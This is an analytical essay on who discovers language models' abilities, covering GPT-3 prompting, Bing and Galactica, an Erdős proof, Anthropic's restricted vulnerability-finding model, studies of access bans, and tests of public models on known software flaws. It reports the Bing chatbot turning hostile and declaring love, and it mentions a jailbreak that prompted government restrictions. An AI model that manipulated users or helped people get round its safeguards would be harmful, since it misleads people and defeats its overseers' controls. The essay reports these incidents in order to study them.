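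Some of the people who found that GPT-3 did better when problems were broken into steps did not realise how important this was. According to Lara Translate, Zach Robertson, then a young computer enthusiast, wrote a post about the technique in 2020 and now remembers little about it. Gwern reports that by 2023 developers routinely trained models on worked reasoning of this kind. Later, according to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison 2025), models trained on mathematics and coding puzzles with automatically checkable answers learned by themselves to break problems into intermediate calculations. The players had noticed an ability that became central to how language models solve problems, though it is unclear how much of the later work goes back to them.

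In the record of 2020 and later additions to it, Gwern lists several abilities besides arithmetic that OpenAI's published tests had understated. GPT-3 had scored below chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but better prompts raised its score above 70%. OpenAI had shown the model ten examples before asking it to translate from French, but two outside researchers found that a simple prompt with no examples worked better. As Gwern puts it, "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence," because a bad answer may only be the result of a bad prompt.

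### Web pages and the million users

In the first weeks of the API, the web developer Sharif Shameem got GPT-3 to write code for web pages from plain-language descriptions. *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* gives the example of "a button that looks like a watermelon". Gwern records other requests, such as one for five buttons with random colours and numbers, and says that the code often worked or needed only minor fixes.

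Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI and co-founder of Anthropic, seems to have been referring to this discovery at a conference in February 2023. According to The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, he said OpenAI found some unexpected abilities while training GPT-3, including speaking Italian and writing Python, but learned from a user's tweet that the model could make websites in JavaScript. He said a developer has to "deploy it to a million people" before discovering some of what a model can do, and he worried that a company could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

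This remark is good evidence that a user told OpenAI something new, because it comes from someone who was in charge of the research. But the discovery was closer to what OpenAI already knew than the remark suggests. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), Amodei recalls being surprised by GPT-3's ability to write Python, since the company had made no special effort to teach it and only 0.1% to 1% of the training data was Python code. OpenAI's launch page for the API also advertised code completion. Shameem extended a known ability to a new language and, more importantly, to people who cannot program. OpenAI soon adopted the idea. Company slides hosted by the GoldLab Foundation (2021) list website layouts from written descriptions among GPT-3's uses, alongside plots, legal text and nutrition labels.

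Shameem made the discovery while OpenAI was still choosing whom to admit to the API, so it didn't take a million people. Shameem was a web developer, an obvious person to try making web pages. The example supports the argument that specialists quickly find uses in their own field better than it supports Amodei's figure of a million users. Amodei may well be right about other abilities, but he didn't name any that took that many users to find.

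### ChatGPT, LaMDA and Claude

By late 2022, three companies had capable conversational language models and had made different decisions about who could use them. OpenAI, which already sold access to its GPT models through an API, launched ChatGPT as a free website in November. Google kept its model, LaMDA, closed. Anthropic gave selected partners access to its model, Claude, before offering it more widely in 2023.

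CNBC's *Investors and techies gather in San Francisco* (2023) says that the technology behind ChatGPT wasn't new, but that its simple interface let the public use software that had been limited to researchers and technology enthusiasts. It is harder to find something that ChatGPT's first users discovered and API customers had missed. CNBC interviewed a consultant who hoped to use tools like ChatGPT to write better Facebook advertisements. Jasper, a company that had raised $125 million the month before ChatGPT appeared, was already selling software that wrote marketing copy, partly with OpenAI's models. For this use, ChatGPT mostly spread what API customers had already discovered.

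ChatGPT also changed more than the interface. It was free, and OpenAI had trained it further with human feedback to follow instructions and hold a conversation. If its users found something new, any of these differences could be responsible. Microsoft's and OpenAI's own explanations don't separate the effects of these changes. Fortune (2023) reported on 18 February that the companies gave user feedback as one reason for sharing the technology with the public, and that Sam Altman had called ChatGPT "incredibly limited" the previous December. These statements explain why the companies wanted users, but not which abilities the companies learned about from them.

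Microsoft's Bing chatbot, built on technology developed with OpenAI, is a clearer example of discovery by users. Microsoft launched it in February 2023 and gave early access to some journalists, researchers and analysts while millions of others waited. Within about a week, these early users had found that it could become hostile or strangely emotional. It told a German student that he was a threat to its security and privacy, and it declared its love to a New York Times columnist. Bowman notes that Microsoft had tested the system extensively before launch.

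Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told the columnist that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". That seems too strong. Microsoft linked the problem to long conversations, and said that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. A tester told to keep talking for two hours might have found it. Fortune (2023) also reported, on 24 February, that an earlier version of the chatbot had unsettled a user in India months before, so Microsoft either did not know about the behaviour or had not fixed it. Publicity in a major newspaper may have mattered more than the number of users, since Microsoft soon changed how the chatbot handled long conversations.

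Something similar happened with Galactica, a model Meta released in 2022 to write scientific-sounding text. Users got it to produce an authoritative account, with citations, of the benefits of eating glass, and Meta took it offline. Neither case required much expertise, but users had to be willing to ask for things the designers did not want.

Outsiders could learn little about LaMDA, a closed model. Google published research on it, but much of what the public heard came from Blake Lemoine, an engineer who spoke out about how human the model seemed and later lost his job. Outsiders could not check his account by talking to LaMDA themselves. The Washington Post reported that competitors abandoned their relatively cautious approach after OpenAI's public releases. If so, ChatGPT led to further outside discoveries both through its own users and by changing what other companies released.

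Closed testing can also turn up unexpected abilities if somebody thinks to look. Before Claude was available, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic tried the company's research language models on tasks they weren't designed for. Larger models were increasingly able to work as simple recommendation systems, with very little training data for that purpose. The researchers also had models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using records of more than 7,000 people in Florida. They believed that nobody should use language models for this, but chose it to show how a harmful ability could appear unnoticed. They thought to test it because they already knew about the controversy over such predictions.

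### An Erdős problem

By 2026, a member of the public could pay for a model able to do original mathematics. In April, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in the subject, gave an open problem to GPT-5.4 Pro through a ChatGPT Pro subscription. The model produced a proof after about 80 minutes.

The problem, number 1196 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions, concerns primitive sets. These are sets of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no number divides another, such as {4, 6, 9}. Erdős gave each set a score by adding up 1/(*n* log *n*) for every number *n* in it. The set of all primes has the highest possible score, about 1.64. Erdős guessed that if sets could contain only numbers above some threshold, the highest possible score would fall towards 1 as the threshold rose. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*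 reports that Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, proved in 2022 that the primes score highest but got stuck on the guess about large numbers.

Price knew none of this history. He was trying Erdős problems on a Monday afternoon, and a single prompt produced what looked to him like a correct solution. He sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge, who realised it was special and contacted experts. Lichtman described the model's raw proof as "quite poor" and said it took an expert to understand it. He and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, then shortened it. Tao said everyone who had worked on the problem had started with the same standard moves. The model instead used a formula well known in related areas of mathematics. Lichtman and Tao both see possible further applications, although Tao thinks it is too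 early to judge the long-term significance.

Price's role was quite different from that of von Hippel's lead users, who know about a need before anyone else does. The problem was on a public list, and a single prompt was enough. OpenAI, or a mathematician with vetted access, could have given every problem on the list to the same model before its release, and AI companies have since used unreleased models on open problems in much this way.

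It is hard to imagine a vetting programme for mathematicians that would have admitted Price. He and Barreto started in late 2025 by giving randomly chosen Erdős problems to the free version of ChatGPT, and an AI researcher then bought them Pro subscriptions to encourage them. Free access let them show that they were worth supporting. Their lack of expertise may have helped, since a specialist might have suggested the standard approach in the prompt. Wide access increased the number of attempts, but a much smaller group of experts decided which one mattered. Without Barreto, Tao and Lichtman, the proof could easily have remained unread in Price's account.

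### How much the famous cases can show

For each of these discoveries, it is possible to think of a narrower release that could have produced it.

| Discovery | Access the finder had | Time it took | A narrower release that might have been enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 can complete code | Open weights | Nine months at most | Fine-tuning access for programmers |
| Step-by-step prompting of GPT-3 | Approved API access, or AI Dungeon | About a month | The API without the game |
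| GPT-3 can write web pages | Approved API access | Weeks | API access for web developers only |
| Bing's behaviour in long chats | Early-access preview | About a week | A few testers told to keep talking |
| Proof of Erdős problem 1196 | Paid consumer subscription | About 80 minutes | Testing by OpenAI on the public list of problems |

The last column relies on hindsight, because it is easy to describe a small group that would have included the right person once the discovery has been made. In June 2020, OpenAI did not know that it should recruit role-playing gamers to test arithmetic. Nobody ran the narrower releases, so there is no record of what they would have missed. Still, these discoveries may not have needed enormous numbers of people. Three of the five in the table came from programmes that admitted only some applicants, although gamers also found one of those three.

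Cases also become famous because they are surprising. Suppose a developer finds 95 of a model's 100 most important uses before launch and outsiders find the other five. Journalists would write about the five, and a collection of their stories would make it look as if outsiders had found everything. GPT-2 helps correct this bias because OpenAI documented the whole release, whether or not anything dramatic happened. After nine months, it had mostly modest applications and no visible misuse to report.

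Discoveries inside a company leave less of a public trace. Shameem's demonstrations were on Twitter within weeks, whereas Amodei's account of GPT-3's ability to write Python came in an interview three years later. Bowman reports that GPT-3's ability to learn a practical task from a handful of examples (few-shot learning) was also apparently unknown until after training. OpenAI's staff discovered this ability, and it was at least as important as anything users discovered that summer. The public record also misses some outside discoveries, because businesses and criminals often keep theirs quiet.

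The failed attempts are also missing. Gwern estimates that it took 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems to find one worth keeping, and three to five for GPT-3 with a good prompt. Readers of the published poems could see how good GPT-3 was at its best but not how often it reached that standard. Scientific American reports that Price regularly gave Erdős problems to the model, but not how many produced nothing. If he had tried only two, the proof would be strong evidence of what any subscriber could expect, but if thousands of people had each tried hundreds, it would be better evidence of the value of having so many people try.

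These objections apply least to GPT-3's arithmetic. OpenAI tested the ability and published the results before outsiders contradicted them, so the case doesn't depend on anyone's memory of what the company knew. Selection bias doesn't undermine it either, because one example is enough to show that a developer with skilled staff can test its own model and seriously underestimate it. Finding out how often this happens would require a list of what the developer knew at launch and a list of everything outsiders found later, for ordinary releases as well as famous ones.

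## Natural experiments: when only some organisations or countries had access

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws to a few dozen organisations and withheld it from everyone else. Software companies usually publish such flaws once they have a fix, so outsiders can compare the number disclosed by the chosen firms with the number disclosed by other firms. The famous cases allow no such direct comparison between people with and without access to a model.

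### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic explained its decision in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding software vulnerabilities and writing working attacks on them, known as exploits. Anthropic expected others to have such models soon, perhaps including people who would not use them safely, and wanted the maintainers of important software to fix what they could first. In Toner's terms, it was trying to use the adaptation buffer. Anthropic also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to refine them on a less risky model.

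By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), an independent developer without access to the model, looked up the OpenBSD fix in the public code and confirmed that the lines around it were 27 years old. He thought the restriction was a reasonable trade-off.

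The project's twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model.

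Glasswing participants were supposed to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source software. This makes Glasswing good evidence about how access affects a directed search, but much weaker evidence about whether vetted users find uses that nobody had in mind. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but that was still security work.

On 22 May, Anthropic reported in its first update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

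Fixing the flaws took longer than finding them. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the model reported 23,019 possible flaws, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. People who find a flaw also conventionally wait up to 90 days before publishing it, so public records from the first months show only a small part of what the partners knew.

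On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications among the industries the company wanted to cover better. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would eventually need such tools. In October it moved the members into a larger verification programme with three levels of access.

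### Comparing firms with and without the model

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied the project using difference-in-differences. A simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of Mythos Preview with the effects of the many other changes in the spring of 2026. For example, Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, who said shortly before the launch that open-source projects had suddenly begun to receive good AI-made security reports instead of worthless ones.

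Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that got access with the change in a group that did not. Suppose that firms with the model go from 30 disclosures a month to 66, while firms without it go from 10 to 11. Disclosures grew by a factor of 2.2 in the first group and 1.1 in the second. The method divides the first factor by the second and attributes the result, a doubling, to the model. This is correct only if disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same rate without it.

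Mosk's main equation is:

log(1 + *N*_it) = α_i + δ_t + β × (Glasswing_i × Post_t) + ε_it

Here *N*_it is the number of vulnerabilities in firm *i*'s products that became public in month *t*. The term α_i accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft having far more software than a router maker, and δ_t accounts for whatever affects all firms in the same month. Glasswing_i × Post_t equals 1 for a firm with access once that access has begun, and 0 otherwise. The last term, ε_it, is the variation that the other terms don't explain. The effect of access is β, and firms with access disclose about e^β times as many vulnerabilities as they would have without it.

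The firms with access in this study are the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compares them with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. Chinese firms are a useful comparison because Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese majority ownership from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could have been among the unnamed participants in April or the new ones in June. They also make similar products, including phones, routers and operating systems. They could use Chinese AI models, but these were weaker at this kind of work.

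### How much more the chosen firms disclosed

Mosk estimates β at 0.784, which means disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. Before the launch, a typical Glasswing firm disclosed 29 vulnerabilities a month, so this is about 36 more a month. The estimate is imprecise because there are only 13 firms in the group. One of Mosk's more cautious tests gives a 95% range of roughly 40% to 240%.

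The simple average rose even more, from 29 disclosures a month to 116. Google and Microsoft account for much of this. From June to September, Google averaged 671 disclosures a month and Microsoft 592, up from 70 and 100 before the launch. The Linux Foundation's average hardly changed, going from 8.9 to 9.5. Mosk's main equation measures proportional growth and gives each firm equal weight, so Google and Microsoft do not dominate the result. Leaving out any one firm still gives an estimated increase of between about 100% and 140%.

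Disclosures rose both for the kind of flaw that AI finds most easily and for other kinds. Errors in how a program handles memory are easy for a model to confirm because they often make the program crash. Disclosures of these roughly doubled, and so did disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who is allowed to see a file. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities rose the most, to about two and a half times their previous level.

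The dates suggest that firms were not clearing out a backlog of old reports. A vendor reserves an identification number for a flaw once it has accepted a report or confirmed the problem. At the Glasswing firms, the median time between reservation and publication fell from 75 days to 22, and there was no increase in flaws that had waited more than three months. Vendors also did not become slower at fixing the flaws reported to them by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers. Mosk's data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%, though only for flaws that vendors had fixed and published.

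The size of the effect depends a lot on the comparison.

| Comparison by Mosk | Change in disclosures at Glasswing firms |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | About +120% |
| The 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | About +90% |
| All Chinese firms, allowing Glasswing firms their own long-term trend | About +100% |
| All Chinese firms, allowing for the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February | About +63% |
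| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 only | About +40% |
| All Chinese firms, pretending that the launch was in April 2025 | About −3% |

The test using an imaginary launch in 2025 shows no effect, as it should. But Chinese firms could not use Anthropic's public models either, so comparing them with Glasswing firms partly measures access to American AI in general. When Mosk allows for a separate change starting in February, when Opus 4.6 came out, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls by almost half, although it remains statistically significant. This adjustment does not cover other American models that became public later in the study period, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The true effect of vetted access to Mythos Preview over those six months could easily be closer to 60% than to 120%.

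The comparison with large non-Chinese firms avoids that problem, because those firms could buy the same public models. This comparison shows a smaller effect, but it ends in May, before the project expanded. The shorter period explains at least part of the difference, because the effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months of access than later.

Some of the 26 firms may also have had Mythos Preview all along. Mosk includes the internet company Cloudflare in this comparison group, but Anthropic's May update names Cloudflare as a partner and credits it with finding 2,000 bugs. Treating a firm with access as one without it usually makes the effect look smaller. The error probably made little difference here, because Mosk's data contain no Cloudflare disclosures for April and May.

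Cloudflare also shows how far disclosures can differ from discoveries, because a company that fixes a flaw in a service it runs itself may have no reason to publish it. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, whereas Anthropic and its partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly the first month. Mosk therefore regards the estimates as a lower limit on how much access increased discovery. That seems right for the number of flaws found, but some of the 10,000 may turn out to be duplicates or less serious than they looked.

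Differences in the law could also distort the comparison. Since 2021, China has required vendors to report vulnerabilities to a ministry within two days and has restricted what anyone may share abroad. A constant difference in the rules would not bias the result, because the method measures only changes. But if China had tightened the rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and Mythos Preview would have looked better than it was. Mosk instead found that Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch, 62 a month compared with 46, and that more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products. But nobody outside China can check for flaws that never reached a public database.

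Finally, Anthropic chose the firms because their software mattered, and the firms had free use of the model and shared tools and advice with one another. Mosk measures the combined effect of the model, the free use and the sharing on some of the world's largest technology companies. A small hospital software company with the same model might find far fewer flaws, or find them and have nobody to fix them.

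### What happened to outside researchers

Large companies have long relied on outside researchers to find flaws in their products, and many pay a bug bounty for each valid report. These researchers did not get access to Mythos Preview, but they now had to compete with companies that did.

Mosk followed 7,237 external researchers credited with finding at least one vulnerability in 2024. A researcher who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch than one who had not worked on it, adjusting for their earlier records. Such a researcher also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the software of other non-Chinese vendors. Researchers were no more likely to stop reporting altogether.

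These percentages describe small numbers. Among the 981 researchers who had done more than half of their work on Glasswing firms' software, the drop amounts to about one fewer flaw every two years. Part of the drop may have begun before the launch, since their reports about these firms were already gradually declining during 2025.

The average Glasswing firm published about 4 flaws a month found by its own security team before it had access, and 32 a month afterwards. Such flaws rose from about 14% to 28% of the firm's disclosures, while the share found by outsiders fell from 61% to 47%. The rest have no named finder. Vetted access moved some discovery from independent researchers to the firms' own staff, as expected when only the staff have the best tool.

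But reports to Glasswing firms from outsiders as a whole tripled, from 18 to 54 per firm each month, a larger absolute increase than in reports from internal teams. Most of the increase came from people who had received no credit in 2024. Some of them may have had access to Mythos Preview, because Mosk counts an AI company's staff as outsiders when they find a flaw in another company's software. That can't be the whole explanation, since reports from individuals with no stated affiliation also tripled. The newcomers may have been using public AI models, and publicity about Mythos may have encouraged them to try, but Mosk's data usually don't show which tools people used.

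This result matters at least as much as the doubling of disclosures for understanding who makes discoveries. A vetted programme can lead outsiders to search elsewhere rather than stop searching. Some of the benefit may have reached firms outside the programme, including Chinese firms, as experienced researchers turned to their code. Too few researchers worked on Chinese products to say how much those firms gained.

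The international gap is clearer. Chinese firms' total disclosures rose from 157 to 193 a month, while those of the Glasswing firms increased severalfold. Windows and iPhone users in China get the same patches as everyone else, but users of Chinese routers anywhere in the world depend on manufacturers that could not use the model. Mosk compares the arrangement to an export control set by a private company.

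### Whether attackers used the new information

Publishing a vulnerability warns users to install the fix but also shows attackers where to look. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. Mosk estimates that after the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese firms.

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell, but the number did not change. Of all the flaws that the Glasswing firms published in an average month, attackers used about 6.5 within three months, and this figure was about the same after the launch as before it. For example, if a firm publishes 200 flaws instead of 100 and attackers use two either way, the share falls from 2% to 1%, but nobody is safer from those two attacks.

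It is still good news that attackers apparently ignored the additional flaws, many of which looked dangerous. A standard scoring system rated them about as likely to be exploited as earlier flaws, and the number with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds compared with large non-Chinese firms. Attackers may have had more flaws to choose from than they could use.

The evidence doesn't support much stronger conclusions. Exploitation is so rare that Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. In the period used for the comparison with Chinese firms, attackers exploited only eight vulnerabilities in Chinese products within three months of publication, against 59 in the Glasswing firms' products. The first evidence of attacks on Chinese products also takes much longer to appear, a median of 175 days after publication. If the project stopped attackers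 from finding flaws first, the benefit would take time to appear, because attackers had probably prepared most of that summer's attacks before April.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Researchers can also learn from a sudden loss of access. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI disabled it for users in Italy until 28 April. The authority's reasons were unrelated to how well Italian programmers were using the model, so in that respect the ban is a cleaner natural experiment than Glasswing, where Anthropic picked the firms.

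In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) analysed the public activity of 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks, from eight weeks before Italy's ban to four weeks after it. During the ban, Italian developers' output of code and new projects fell by 6.4% relative to developers in the other two countries, and their use of programming languages that were new to them fell by 8.4%. After the ban ended, knowledge-sharing activities, such as reviewing other people's code and reporting bugs, rose by 9.6%.

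The drop in output is large if many of these developers weren't using ChatGPT. If a quarter of them were, an average fall of 6.4% would mean that those users produced about a quarter less on average, even though they could still use other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot. The increase in knowledge sharing is harder to interpret. Bonabi and colleagues measure it against the weeks before the ban, when Italians also had access, so getting ChatGPT back would only explain a return to the old level. Developers may have been catching up on postponed work, or publicity about the ban may have attracted new ChatGPT users.

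In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) reached a very different conclusion about the same event. They compared over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, using the four working days after the ban and the same four days the week before. Experienced Italian developers did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced ones were about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day during the first two working days, and the quality of their work improved.

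Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down, because its code was often wrong and beginners found the errors hard to spot. Bonabi and colleagues object that the four days studied are too short to judge software development, which goes through cycles of design, testing and feedback. In their own, longer study, they found that less experienced developers gained the most productivity from ChatGPT. The longer study seems more informative about ordinary work, though it also leaves more time for something else to change in Italy.

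Kreitmeir and Raschky reported a different result in an earlier version of the shorter study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They found that software releases by Italian developers with an employer or other affiliation fell by about 50% for two working days. Releases are rare, since a developer has only a 2.4% chance of making one on a given day, and broader measures of output showed no clear change. The 2024 paper replaced this version. Italians also searched more for ways around the ban, such as virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country. People who got around the ban kept their access, so the effect of losing it may be larger than any of these comparisons suggest.

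None of this measures discovery directly. The closest result is the fall in developers' use of programming languages that were new to them, which suggests ChatGPT helped people attempt things they had not done before. But other developers already knew those languages. Someone who finds a new use for a model may do so only once in years of work, so four weeks of data from one country will rarely capture it. Users in other countries also kept experimenting during the ban. If Italy had 3% of ChatGPT's users, the ban would have reduced the expected number of people finding a given use that month by only about 3%, and Italians could read about the discovery once they regained access.

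Service outages have the same weakness and usually last hours rather than weeks. They often affect every country at once, which leaves no obvious comparison group. Some researchers have instead studied people who go without AI for a while. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a diary study of how knowledge workers experienced this. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a study of people's social lives in which 625 American ChatGPT users were randomly assigned to give up AI for either one day or two weeks.

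A similar experiment could count the new uses people find, and random assignment would remove most doubts about who gets access. But it would need different participants, because the 625 users had all agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who had just built a business on an unusual use of ChatGPT would probably refuse.

### The restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to new models from two companies in quick succession. An order on 12 June barred foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public, while access to Mythos 5 was more restricted. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for everyone.

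In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the directive was prompted by a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. Governments, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had tested those safeguards for thousands of hours before the release without finding a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request. The one that worried the government was much narrower and essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, which other public models could also find.

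On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported roughly 20 partners. The same day, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline.

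Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI sought clearance for Sol customers by giving the government their names, and the government responded with feedback. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary system in which agencies could examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but the agencies had not finished designing it. Critics pointed out that the government had published no criteria for choosing customers and offered no way to appeal. In the meantime, a Commerce Department centre tested the model, and Sol launched in July with government approval (Quartz, 2026).

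OpenAI agreed to the limited preview but objected to making it the "long-term default". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it argued that such a process keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and international partners who need them. It accepted the delay as the quickest way to a broad release. OpenAI has a commercial interest in wider sales, but Mosk's results give some support to its point about defenders. The firms that had Mythos Preview disclosed many more flaws, and firms outside the programme could not use the model to do the same.

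A developer can still learn something from a preview with 20 customers. OpenAI wanted to know whether its safeguards would interfere with legitimate work, and a few busy software companies could find that out quickly. OpenAI had also used over 700,000 hours of computing time to search for jailbreaks automatically, which is the kind of search that least needs outside users.

Mosk's main comparison of firms runs to the end of September and so includes these weeks, but Mosk does not estimate the effect of the June restrictions. That would be difficult, partly because Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. If it had cut off only foreigners, as the order required, researchers could have compared them with Americans who still had the same models. Fable 5 had also been public for only a few days, so there was little record of normal use, and customers could switch to Anthropic's older models,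 which the order did not cover. Sol was restricted for about two weeks, and OpenAI did not initially name the approved customers. To measure the effect of either restriction, a researcher would need the companies' own records of who had access on which days and what they did with it.

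## Controlled tests: could people without access have found the same things?

Firms with Claude Mythos Preview disclosed many more security flaws than firms without it, but this doesn't prove they needed Mythos to find them. Older models might have found the same flaws if someone had spent as much time and money looking. Withholding a new model keeps an ability from attackers for a while if no public model has it, but otherwise mostly delays other people noticing that public models have it too.

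Anthropic described some of Mythos's discoveries publicly once the software's maintainers had fixed them, so outsiders could test other models on the old code. Most of those who did had a commercial interest in the results. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc Security sell tools for finding flaws in code. Anthropic also benefits if people think its restricted model is uniquely powerful.

### Recognising a flaw in the right piece of code

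In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (April 2026), AISLE's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, reported testing eight small, cheap or open-weight models. He gave each model one function, a short section of a program, from the FreeBSD operating system. Mythos had found a 17-year-old flaw in this function, which copied data from the network into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it would fit. All eight models spotted the problem on the first attempt. One of them cost $0.11 per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

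The results varied much more on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which depends on how the system compares very large numbers. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b explained it completely, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, explained most of it. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the first flaw, classified the code as robust.

Fort had told the models where the data came from and, for the OpenBSD flaw, hinted at the kind of arithmetic to consider. He accepts that the results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve searching on their own.

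A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in FreeBSD's repaired code. Fort ran six models three times each on the flawed and repaired versions. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs (100% sensitivity) but cleared the repaired code in only 6 of 18 (33% specificity). A program that called everything vulnerable would also flag all the flawed code, so the eight-out-of-eight result means little by itself.

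Low specificity is a problem in a search because most code is sound. Suppose 10 functions out of 10,000 have a serious flaw. At Fort's rates, the models would flag all 10, along with about 6,660 of the 9,990 sound ones, and a reviewer would have to read more than 600 reports for each real flaw. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because most code looks less like a flawed function than a repaired function does. But even a specificity of 99% would produce about 100 false alarms for 10 real flaws.

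### Searching for it

Someone who doesn't know about a flaw has to decide where to look, what kind of mistake to look for and when to stop. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested part of this by giving five models the whole file containing each flaw, and then only the relevant function. The prompt simply asked for the vulnerability, and each model had eight tries.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used a more elaborate method with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The model first divided a file into sections, then separate copies each examined one section and could look up other files. Both models found a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, every time. They had only partial success with flaws in the video software FFmpeg and in wolfSSL, another cryptography library. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

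In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) of University College London gave three models the right files for six flaws, without hints, and counted 6 successful rediscoveries in 54 attempts. GPT-5.5 made five of them. The paper attributes the sixth to Claude Opus 4.7, but the model identifier is for Opus 4, from May 2025, so the result probably isn't evidence about Opus 4.7.

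| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | One function, with background or hints | All 8 models found it | 1 of 8 models explained it fully |
| Semgrep | One function | 0 of 40 runs fully correct, about 25 close | 3 of 40 runs fully correct, about 25 close |
| Semgrep | The whole file | 0 of 40 runs fully correct, 2 close | 0 of 40 runs fully correct, 1 close |
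| Vidoc Security | The whole file, which the model divided up | 6 of 6 runs found it | 3 of 6 runs found it |
| David and Gervais | The whole file, with a small budget | 4 of 9 runs found it | 0 of 9 runs found it |

The testers graded the answers differently, Semgrep most strictly, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs and found it in all three Vidoc runs. Someone who tried only Semgrep's simple prompt would have concluded that Opus 4.6 couldn't find this flaw. But Vidoc doesn't give the number of false reports, and its method divided the FreeBSD file into 42 sections, each of which could have produced false reports.

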